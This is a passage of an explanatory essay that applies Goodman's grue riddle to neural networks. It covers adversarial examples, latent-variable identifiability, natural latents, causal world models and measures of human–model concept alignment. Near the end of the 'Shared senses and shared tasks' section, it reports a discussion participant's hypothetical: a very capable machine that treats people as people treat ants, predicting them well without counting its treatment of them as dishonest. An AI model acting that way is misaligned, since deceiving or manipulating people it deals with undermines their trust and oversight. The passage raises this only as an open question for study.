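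Other work from 2026 suggests that the spread of such personas is partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often a model shows a persona inside and outside the area of its fine-tuning. When the two rates were plotted against each other on a scale that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, five models followed roughly the same line. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that what a model learns while playing one role spreads more widely if the network represents that role similarly to its default role. By this account, the old-fashioned voice in the bird case spread because nothing in the training marked it as a special role. That is plausible, but neither paper tests it on bird names.

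### Has anyone asked a language model about grue?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether language models project "green" or "grue". A test using those words would prove little, since the models' training data includes decades of philosophy in which "green" is the right answer. A better test would use new predicates with the same structure. The closest experiments compare models with people on other problems of induction.

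Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, asked people and models how far a property of some things, such as one kind of animal, extends to others. GPT-4's judgments mostly matched people's, but those of the older GPT-3.5 did not. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also found that language models matched human behaviour well on rules that join concepts using words such as "and" and "or".

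GPT-4o, a model from 2024, differed from people in a number game from *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025). Given the numbers 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favour the rule "ends in 3" over "odd". Among the numbers from 1 to 100, ten end in 3 and fifty are odd, so if someone picks each number at random from those that follow the rule, these four are 5⁴, or 625, times as likely under "ends in 3". GPT-4o showed the human preference only when the researchers told it which rules to consider. This kind of evidence can't favour green over grue, because both make the observed emeralds equally likely.

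Language models have also chosen explanations that were longer than necessary. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) includes a puzzle with invented words in which three individuals are rainy. All three are gompers, two of them because they are dropants and every dropant is a gomper. "Every gomper is rainy" explains why all three are rainy, but one model added "Every dropant is rainy", which already follows. The addition is harmless here because it makes no new prediction, but it shows that a network's bias towards simple functions need not make it state the simplest hypothesis when asked for one.

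### Features people cannot see

The unexpected rules described so far use features that people can recognise once someone points them out. Image classifiers also use features that people do not notice at all. Researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Such an altered input is called an *adversarial example*. When one network misclassified an altered image, others often did too, and even gave it the same wrong label, although researchers had at first expected each network to have its own weaknesses.

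Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that imperceptible changes to a photograph can fool a network because they alter features that help it classify ordinary photographs. They changed photographs in this way and labeled each one with the network's wrong answer, so a picture that looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". Networks trained only on these images still classified ordinary photographs well. The networks could not have learned to recognize cats from the visible dogs, so the changes must have carried information also present in photographs of real cats. When the researchers removed features of this kind from ordinary training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on normal photographs.

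The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that these findings reopen Goodman's riddle. Quine had argued that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that picks out useful predicates. Buckner points out that this never ruled out other useful predicates that human eyes and brains don't register, and networks seem to have found some. He speculates that similar features may help networks predict how proteins fold, a task at which they had overtaken scientists' hand-written models. If so, scientists who used only the predicates that come naturally to humans would miss useful regularities.

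Ilyas and colleagues found that these features held up on photographs the networks had not seen, whereas nobody can test grue before *t*. The features are better evidence against the idea that only familiar predicates are projectible. Goodman's rule would allow them for an ordinary photograph of a panda, where the visible and invisible features agree. In the altered photograph, the two kinds of feature conflict, and the rule selects "panda".

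Buckner's main question is whether such a feature belongs to the things in the picture or is an *artefact* of how the network processes them. His example of an artefact is lens flare, the bright streaks in a photograph taken towards the sun. The streaks help to predict where the light is coming from, but they are not in the scene. However, a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds see colours that we can't, and some plumage that looks dull to us is vivid to them.

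Buckner suggests two ways to tell whether a feature is real. Researchers can check whether very different methods find the same feature, as sociologists do when they compare answers from several kinds of survey. They can also change the feature and see what happens. Removing lens flare does not affect the sun, but if altering a pattern in a protein changes how it folds, the pattern is probably real. Buckner adds that much depends on one's purpose, since a film director may want the flare.

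Adversarial examples fool networks with different designs and training sets, which is some evidence that the features are real. The evidence is limited, because the networks may share an artefact if they were all trained in much the same way. A stronger test would compare a network that learns from labels with one that learns without them, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures. Some of the features may also not be so alien. Buckner describes a 2019 study by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone in which people guessed, better than chance, which labels a network had given to images that looked like nonsense.

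Even a complete answer to Buckner's question would not settle which features to project. An artefact is safe to use while the method stays the same, just as lens flare is a reliable cue for someone who always uses the same camera. A real feature, such as the water behind the birds, can stop being predictive when circumstances change.

### Learners that cannot read the date

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) turns the riddle into a theorem about what a learner can read, and so addresses whether any design can exclude grue altogether. He and Wu call a quantity a *coordinate* if it keeps taking new values as the input gets longer, as a date, a count or a position does. For every learner that uses a coordinate when it answers, there is another that behaves identically in every situation that arises in training but differently in some later one. The second learner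 can be constructed by changing only the first one's answers for coordinate values that never came up in training.

The problem shows up in practice when a network has to reverse a string of symbols. He and Wu report that a transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but performed at chance by length 50. Its training had included no positions beyond the fortieth, and so had not determined what the network should do there.

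Their own system uses a counter instead of reading positions. The counter goes up as symbols arrive and down as the system produces its answer. The part that makes decisions can look up only what the system received when the counter last had its current value. That leaves eight possible situations for this task, and all eight occur in strings of two symbols. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with a larger counter, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake.

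The researchers built the memory themselves, and the system learned only how to control it. They also note that a controller with too many internal states could keep count internally and change its answers after a certain number. The design works mainly because reversing a string is the same task at every length. Like McCarthy's restricted language for robots, it excludes grue through a built-in assumption that the date doesn't matter.

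Ordinary networks have no such restriction, so they can represent grue-like rules, but their biases make a change at an arbitrary date unlikely. The network would have to combine the date with a feature that already fits every example by itself, and training would not reward this extra step. This protection is weak when the rival rule needs no extra step. Running to the right was no harder to learn than finding the coin, and the background was easier to detect than the bird. Networks can be expected to depart from human concepts in cases like these, and a designer can't find such departures by looking for rules that seem contrived.

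## Under what conditions must two learners arrive at the same concepts?

If designers can't find where a network's concepts differ from human ones by looking for contrived rules, it would help to know when the concepts must match. Data alone can't guarantee a match, because two learners can agree about every observation anyone will ever make and still base their predictions on different concepts.

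### Two sets of factors behind the same pictures

Many results on this question concern *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that a learner infers to explain or summarise what it observes. Suppose a program draws pictures of stones, and for each picture it picks a size and a hue at random, independently of each other. Could a learner that sees only the pictures work out that the program picks size and hue?

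Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it could not without further assumptions. Say that the size z₁ and the hue z₂ each follow the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define two new numbers:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Like size and hue, u and v are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. A second program could pick u and v at random, convert them into a size and a hue, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. In this program, changing u alone changes both the size and the hue. The pictures give no evidence that size and hue are the basic factors rather than u and v. Locatello and colleagues extended the argument to other continuous distributions by converting each factor to a bell curve, mixing the results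 in any of infinitely many ways, and converting back.

Goodman's symmetry argument has the same structure. The formulas that recover size and hue, z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2, have the same form as those that define u and v. The symmetry also holds for *h* (green or not) and *s* (not examined before *t*, or examined). If *h* and *s* are independent tosses of a fair coin, then so are *g* = *h* XOR *s* and *s*. However, using u and v never causes a learner to predict wrongly. Such a learner is more like Network 2, which stored grue and named every colour correctly, than like someone who expects blue emeralds.

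Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of pictures, using six methods meant to represent each factor separately. Settings and random starting values mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good networks without knowing the true factors. They left open the possibility of success, since real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) still describes the problem as generally unsolvable without additional structure.

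### What makes the factors unique

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data can determine its hidden parts. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, state the general difficulty in one line. If a rule f turns factors z into observations, then for any reversible recoding m,

f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z))).

The recoded factors m(z), with a rule that first undoes the recoding, fit the data as well as the original factors z. Limiting which rules or factors the learner may consider, or giving it richer data, rules out some of these recodings.

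One such limit requires every factor to have *anchor features*, observed features that depend on that factor alone. A pixel that depends only on hue depends on both u and v, so it can't be an anchor for either. A camera's reading is something like an anchor for green, but the designer has to decide to require anchors.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, instead let the learner see an extra variable, such as the time of each observation. Suppose that size has a variance of 4 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, while hue always has a variance of 1. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between these variances, so it is 1.5 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon. Independent variables have zero covariance, so u and v are dependent in the morning. Size and hue are independent all day, so a learner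 that looks for factors that are always independent will reject u and v. In *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026), the extra information is which recordings come from the same physical system.

The same method can separate green from grue, but only with data from before and after *t*. Suppose that 90 per cent of stones are green and the others blue, whenever they are first examined. Then 90 per cent of the stones first examined before *t* are grue, but only 10 per cent of those first examined later. Greenness is therefore independent of *s*, unlike grueness. A learner that has seen only stones from before *t* cannot make this comparison, because *s* has been 0 every time.

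Experiments are a third remedy. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang, 2022) proved that a learner can identify the factors, apart from their order and scale, if it has data from interventions that fix the factors at chosen values. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that some ambiguity remains unless the learner gets more direct supervision.

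It is hard to know whether an action changed one factor and left the others alone. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will not change. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts only an attempt in which A stays the same. If people interpret actions like this, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the data collected without interventions.

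A grue speaker can do what Sofia does. The English speaker and the grue speaker disagree about whether examining a stone leaves its colour or its grueness unchanged, so each can accuse the other of counting a change to two factors as a change to one. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss several ways of interpreting actions that avoid the circularity, but all require assumptions about which actions count as which interventions. Scientists usually make these assumptions without stating them, and although the assumptions are often reasonable, they introduce a preference for green.

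Even a unique answer may not match a human concept. Moran and Aragam point out that standard statistical methods often find well-defined factors that nobody can interpret. They also note that "size" can mean physical size, file size or the size of a population. To get the intended concept, researchers usually add labels or other information from people.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the conjecture that a wide variety of learners in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. It resembles the philosophical idea of natural kinds but is a prediction about learners. *Convergence of abstractions* explains why AI researchers care about the hypothesis. People state their values using human concepts, so a machine needs sufficiently precise versions of the same concepts to pursue those values.

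Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe something with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of values. They may use different latent variables to explain how the parts are related. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

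- *Mediation*: given its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither part carries any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: each part by itself is enough to work out its value.

For example, temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium. One can estimate it from either region, and given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region carry almost no information about those in the other.

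The theorem is that any variable that Alice can work out from either part is fixed by any variable of Bob's that makes the parts independent. In the exact case, the proof is short. Call Alice's variable A. Since she can work it out from either part, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Now suppose that Bob's variable has the value b, and let p be the probability, given b, that A has some particular value a. When A equals a, both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) equal a. Given b, the two parts are independent, so the probability of this is p × p. Therefore

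p = p²,

and p must be 0 or 1. Given b, every value of A is either certain or impossible, so b fixes A.

Each bag in a stack contains only red or only white marbles, with equal chance, and X₁ and X₂ are the colours of two marbles from the same bag. The bag's colour is a natural latent because either marble reveals it and, once we know it, the marbles are independent. Suppose Bob never thinks about the colours of bags and instead explains the marbles by the bag's supplier. If every supplier sells bags of just one colour, the supplier's name determines the bag's colour, as the theorem requires. But if one supplier sells red and white bags equally often, knowing the supplier doesn't make the marbles independent, because two marbles from one of its bags always match, whereas independent ones would match half the time. Bob then needs a finer concept, and any concept that makes the marbles independent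 must determine the bag's colour.

Bob's concept can also contain more than Alice's, since the supplier can't be inferred from a marble. If both learners use natural latents for the same parts, each learner's variable determines the other's, so they are the same variable with different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that only natural latents come with the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once he knows X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. The guarantee must hold for every latent variable Bob could use, so X₁ alone must determine Alice's variable. By the same argument, X₂ alone must determine it too.

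Few real cases meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so it also has an approximate version. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch usually shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair toss has 1 bit). The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

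Natural latents don't always exist, and it is unclear how many human concepts they cover. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the standard examples for being things like gases, dogs and trees, and rarely "friendship" or "goodness". A commenter doubts that "chair" corresponds to a natural latent, since stools and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

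### Does the theorem exclude grue?

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities, but before *t* they may agree on only some of them. Suppose the marbles are green or blue. Alice expects all the marbles in a bag to be the same colour, while Bob expects them to be the same schmolor, either all grue or all bleen. Someone examines one marble from a new bag before *t* and another only after *t*.

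| Marble examined before *t* | Marble examined after *t* | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | 1/2 | 0 |
| green | blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| blue | green | 0 | 1/2 |
| blue | blue | 1/2 | 0 |

Alice and Bob each have a perfect natural latent. Alice can work out the bag's colour from either marble, and Bob can work out its schmolor. The theorem doesn't apply because they disagree about the pairs, and the two conditions give no reason to prefer Alice's latent to Bob's.

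If both marbles come out before *t*, Alice and Bob agree about the pairs, and the theorem applies. It implies that Alice's "green bag" corresponds to Bob's "grue bag". An interpreter who relied on this result would translate "grue" as "green", and every test before *t* would confirm the translation. The translation would be wrong after *t*, like the engineer's label on the unit in Network 2.

Now suppose the two learners agree about all cases, including those after *t*. Let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of one stone, each with a label that records whether anyone examined the stone before *t*. Apart from unrelated details such as the angle, the photographs share two facts, *h* and *s*. The pairs (*h*, *s*) and (*g*, *s*) are both natural latents with four possible values. Under the theorem they are the same variable with its values named differently, so the theorem gives no reason to divide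 those values into green and blue rather than grue and bleen. Locatello and colleagues' ambiguity remains, and so does Network 2. If the photographs have no labels, colour qualifies as a natural latent and grue does not, because nobody can tell from such a photograph whether the stone is grue. This favours green, but only for learners whose observations leave out the date.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same parts. They can use different names for the values of each part, since renaming doesn't affect independence. This is an advantage over measures of simplicity, which depend on the description language. But a different division can make a natural latent disappear. With Alice's one-colour bags, for example, the parts could be the colour of the first marble and whether the second marble matches it. The second part is then always "yes", so it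 carries no information about the bag's colour, and the colour is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, which is sensible, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Insisting on it means treating some ways of dividing up the world as better than others, much as Lewis did.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a rival account that might help to choose the parts. On this account, a division is better when describing the parts separately takes few more bits than describing the whole. But the number of bits depends on the description language, so a grue speaker could again get the opposite result.

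### Learning from what people write

In practice, machines and people have more in common than the theorem assumes. Language models learn an entrenched vocabulary from human text, which also shows how people extend their words to new cases. A chemist writes that emeralds are green without giving a date, and a novelist may mention what colour a stone would have been if nobody had found it. To predict such sentences accurately, a model has to reproduce human inferences as well as human labels.

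Some evidence suggests that models pick up human categories in this way. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that BERT and ELMo, two early language models, consistently distinguished names of people from other names, although nobody had given the paper's method that category. The models also drew distinctions outside linguists' standard lists, such as one between large and small numbers, so human text does not confine a model to the categories that people had already written down.

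The categories can also be hard to identify. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) extracted a system of categories from ChatGPT's answers, including living organisms and inanimate objects, but doubted that the model uses such a system in any strict sense. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025) used a model's responses to place genres in a space of features. The positions were broadly consistent but shifted with the wording of the request.

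A more basic objection is that all the text comes from before *t*. Dorst's point about the record of past projections applies here. A model could connect the word "green" with grue things and still predict every sentence correctly, including "Emeralds will be green next century", because it only has to predict the words. The difference would show only when someone connected the model to a camera after *t*. Comparing responses does not remove the difficulty. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes to certify a term for use between two AI agents if they rarely disagree when they apply it to the same observable events. A green speaker and a grue speaker would pass this test on any events from before *t*.

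Training on human text is probably still the best reason to expect a language model to use ordinary words in ordinary ways. It gives less reason to expect human concepts where the model forms features that people have no word for, or where people disagree. *Convergence of abstractions* mentions disputes about whether a colour is blue or green and about how "freedom" applies to a particular situation.

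### Success when the world changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it, which describes what influences what and how strongly. The models of any two agents that both do this must therefore approximately agree.

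A simple bet shows how a person could extract the model. Suppose that a hidden marble is red 20 per cent of the time and white otherwise. An experimenter tells the agent that, with probability q, she will replace the marble with a red one. The chance of red is then

q + 0.2(1 − q),

which reaches 1/2 when q is 0.375. An agent that always makes the better bet will switch from white to red at exactly that point. Someone who sees where it switches can calculate the original 20 per cent without asking the agent or looking inside it. Richens and Everitt used mixtures of interventions in a similar way to recover the causal relations among many variables, including some that the agent never observes.

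This result counts against shortcuts. A network that reverses its answers about cats and dogs when the top-left pixel turns yellow will fail as soon as someone recolours the pixel. But the theorem requires success under interventions on every variable in the environment, and an engineer can't change the date to one after *t*. She can only predict that the network will succeed then, and that prediction is itself an induction. Richens and Everitt also start from a given set of variables. Their result concerns the information contained in an agent's decisions, not how the agent stores it, and Network 2 would pass every test of this kind.

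Later work varied the agent's goals instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed that one can use the choices of an agent that is good at goals with many steps to estimate how likely its environment is to respond in a given way to an action. If a response has a probability of 1/2 and the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 201 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.05. In simulations, their method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model.

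The proof assumes that these probabilities never change. A world in which newly dug emeralds are green before *t* and blue afterwards breaks this assumption. Adding the date to the description of each situation might fix this, but the proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and no agent can go back to a date before *t*. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude grue-like worlds.

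*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to a result about shared concepts. It covers agents that see only part of their environment and perform well only on average. If two such agents perform close enough to optimally and store no unnecessary distinctions, they must group situations in the same way wherever the grouping matters to their decisions, up to a reversible recoding. This would count against Network 2, which keeps four combinations of *g* and *s* apart when naming colours requires only two groups. However, real networks store a great deal that they don't need, so requiring them to store no unnecessary distinctions is a strong condition. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. The difference between green and grue is such a distinction before *t*.

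### Shared senses and shared tasks

Machines also seem to behave more like people when they receive similar sensory input. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) found that networks trained on natural images matched human behaviour in decision tasks better than networks trained on abstract symbols. The symbol-trained networks matched it better when researchers gave them natural images and retrained only their input stage. The difference between the two kinds of network seems to depend more on how they receive their input than on what they do with it afterwards.

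Shared tasks can also help two learners arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts. For example, a colour-sorting machine with little memory would tend to store colour and discard the date. This would explain convergence without a shared language, though so far it is an intuition and has not been proved for trained networks.

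Neither kind of sharing guarantees that learners will agree after *t*, since the two foragers shared both and still disagreed about which berries to avoid. Machines also share less with people as they acquire different sensors and do different work. In the discussion of *A Test Suite for Concepts*, one participant mentions studies in which dogs grouped objects by size and texture more than people did, and suggests that useful concepts may depend on goals. Another asks whether honesty makes sense only between agents who deal with each other on a similar level. People who set poisoned traps for ants do not think they are lying to the ants. A very capable machine that stood in the same relation to people might predict their behaviour extremely well and still not apply "dishonest" to how it treats them.

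## How closely do the concepts of trained models match human ones?

Trained models sort everyday things into much the same broad categories as people do, but they match people less closely on which things within a category are most alike. How close the match looks depends on the measure. Every measure covers only the cases in its test, so a model could score perfectly and still differ from people in a grue-like way on other cases.

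### How researchers measure a match

In an *odd-one-out* test, a person or a model gets three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice shows which pair seems most alike in that context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which may go together as food if the third object is a table, but may not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common. The test works on any model that can answer questions, even if researchers can't look inside it.

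With access to a network's internal activity, researchers can compute a *similarity matrix*, a table that records how alike the network treats every pair of items. Two networks may have different numbers of units, which prevents matching their activity unit by unit, but their tables for the same items have the same rows and columns, so researchers can correlate them entry by entry. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives most weight to the broadest differences among the items. Nearest-neighbour measures compare only which items are closest to each other in each network.

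A third method clusters a model's representations and compares the clusters with human categories. The usual score, adjusted mutual information, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the overlap expected by chance.

All these measures are designed to ignore some differences. The learner described earlier stored the mixtures u and v, while another could store a stone's size z₁ and hue z₂. Both learners place every pair of stones equally far apart, because u² + v² = z₁² + z₂² and the same holds for the differences between two stones. Their similarity matrices therefore match perfectly, even though changing u alone changes both size and hue.

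The measures can also miss a grue-like difference. Network 1 reported whether a stone was green, and Network 3 reported whether it was grue as if that were its colour. If all the test stones were examined before *t*, or none were, the two networks treat the same pairs as alike and get a perfect score. In the second case, Network 3 labels every green stone blue and every blue stone green, but it still groups the same stones together. Only a pair with one stone examined before *t* and one not examined before *t* reveals the difference. A researcher who thinks of it can include such pairs in the test if *s* stands for a new camera or a new group of users, but not if it stands for a future date.

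### Do models converge as they grow?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Unlike the theorem about natural latents, this is a claim about actual networks. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

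Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it. For its caption, they listed the ten captions that the language model placed nearest, and they counted how many of these belonged to the listed pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, but the best score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

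They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same ones. A learner trained to tell which observations occur close together will, under some conditions, give events *a* and *b* a similarity of

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

plus a constant. The numerator is how often they occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. Two events that each fill a tenth of the time would coincide 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 4 per cent of the time, their similarity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. These frequencies are the same whether one records the events as pictures or as sentences, so both learners arrive at the same similarities.

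Huh and colleagues compared human colour perception with two arrangements of colours, one based on how often colours occur together in images and the other on how language models represent colour names. Both roughly reproduced how near or far apart people perceive colours to be. But the argument concerns similarities between events that have already occurred, and a green speaker and a grue speaker who had seen the same events would agree on how often those events occurred together. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that real pictures and sentences carry different information, and that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could itself produce convergence.

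Some later work supports the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that also fit human judgments. Other researchers have found problems with the measures.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks, which have more units per layer, get higher chance scores on measures such as CKA. Deeper networks score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 such pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recomputed the best match many times, and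 counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually reached. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when measured by nearest neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

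*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. A collection of 1,024 pictures may include only two cars, so the vision model and the language model both match one with the other. Given millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, and the language model a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for pictures against text, using ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score for pictures against text held steady only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of its items.

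Captions longer than 100 to 250 words brought little further improvement, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the gap. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported has also weakened. Recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer match vision models more closely, although the trend partly continues on older tests of language prediction.

Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million is a hard test that two people might also fail, and a score of 0.008 is far above chance. But convergence on a single representation would require agreement on fine detail, and Koepke and colleagues found little such agreement between pictures and text.

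Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Networks of similar design evidently process the same sentences in similar ways even before training, so a high score alone is not evidence of shared concepts.

Better evidence comes from changing a representation and seeing what happens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a network's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. These directions in vision and language models mostly matched after a single rotation. A further experiment added a word's rotated direction from a text-only model to the activity of a model that describes images. The second model then named a different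 object, but only in the part of the image where the direction was added. The two models therefore use these directions in similar ways, at least for the words and images tested.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity doesn't settle what a representation is about. It draws on the *disjunction problem* in the philosophy of mind. Suppose the same mental state occurs when someone sees a horse and when she sees a cow on a dark night. The problem is to explain why the state is a thought of a horse and not of "a horse, or a cow on a dark night", which has the same disjunctive form as "grue". The objection is a good one, because even a perfect match between two networks on every case so far wouldn't settle what either one represents.

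### Millions of odd-one-out choices

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared models with people directly in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. Earlier researchers had asked 12,340 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. They collected 4.7 million choices covering 1,854 objects, or about 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible sets. Du and colleagues collected as many choices from ChatGPT-3.5, using written descriptions of the objects, and from Gemini Pro Vision, an early Google model, using pictures.

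They then gave each object a score of zero or more on each of 66 dimensions, and adjusted these until the scores predicted the choices. Most scores had to be zero or close to zero. This requirement excludes most mixtures like u and v and makes the dimensions easier to interpret, but it is an assumption the researchers imposed on the data.

31 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's 66 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. Only people had dimensions for red, white and black, while the models had some narrower ones, such as frozen treats and livestock. The descriptions given to ChatGPT rarely conveyed what an object looked like, which may explain why it had no colour dimensions, but Gemini was given the pictures and had none either.

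Such models may still have a concept of red. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and other sensations. The ratings correlated with human ones and reproduced the colour wheel. A model can encode the fact that tomatoes and fire engines are both red and still not group them together when asked for the odd one out.

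How closely a model's concepts appear to match human ones can depend heavily on how the model is questioned. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), similarities based on a language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the human ones, while those based on its direct ratings of pairs accounted for 14 per cent. People's answers produced much the same similarities whichever method the researchers used. The study tested an older model, but its results are a reason not to infer a model's concepts from a single task.

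People also differ from one another. In the human data that Du and colleagues used, the best possible prediction of an individual's choice would be right 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives a similar limit, 67.67 per cent. Even a model that always made the majority's choice would therefore disagree with individual people about a third of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably arbitrary, since many sets of three have no obvious odd one out. When Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same questions repeatedly, the corresponding limit was 65.1 per cent, so ChatGPT was about as inconsistent with itself as people were with one another.

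### Compression and colour words

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological studies from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They clustered each model's representations of the items. At the best layer, the clusters had a typical adjusted mutual information of about 0.55 with the human categories. Model size made little difference, and BERT, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times larger.

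The models matched human judgments less well within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close a model's representation of each item, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category, such as "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

They also compared how efficiently people and models group things, by adding two costs:

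total = complexity + spread.

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they are all in one category, 1 bit if they form two categories of four, and 3 bits if each has its own category. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category. Using fewer categories reduces complexity but usually increases spread. The models' clusters had a lower total of complexity and spread than the human categories in every comparison. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly.

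The comparison favours the models, however. The clustering method tries to minimise the spread within groups in the model's own representations, and the total then rewards low spread. Human categories were not chosen to reduce that spread. The weak correlations within categories are better evidence that model and human concepts differ, though asking a model which bird is more typical might give a different answer from measuring distances.

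By another measure, human categories are very efficient. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) describes a 2018 study of colour words by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues. They measured complexity, which is how much information a word carries about the shade the speaker has in mind, and accuracy, which is how well a listener can recover that shade. Both increase as a language moves from a single word for all colours towards a separate word for every shade. Human languages came close to the greatest accuracy possible for their complexity. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) adds that the theory that languages balance the two efficiently explains much of the variation between languages and why people name some shades inconsistently.

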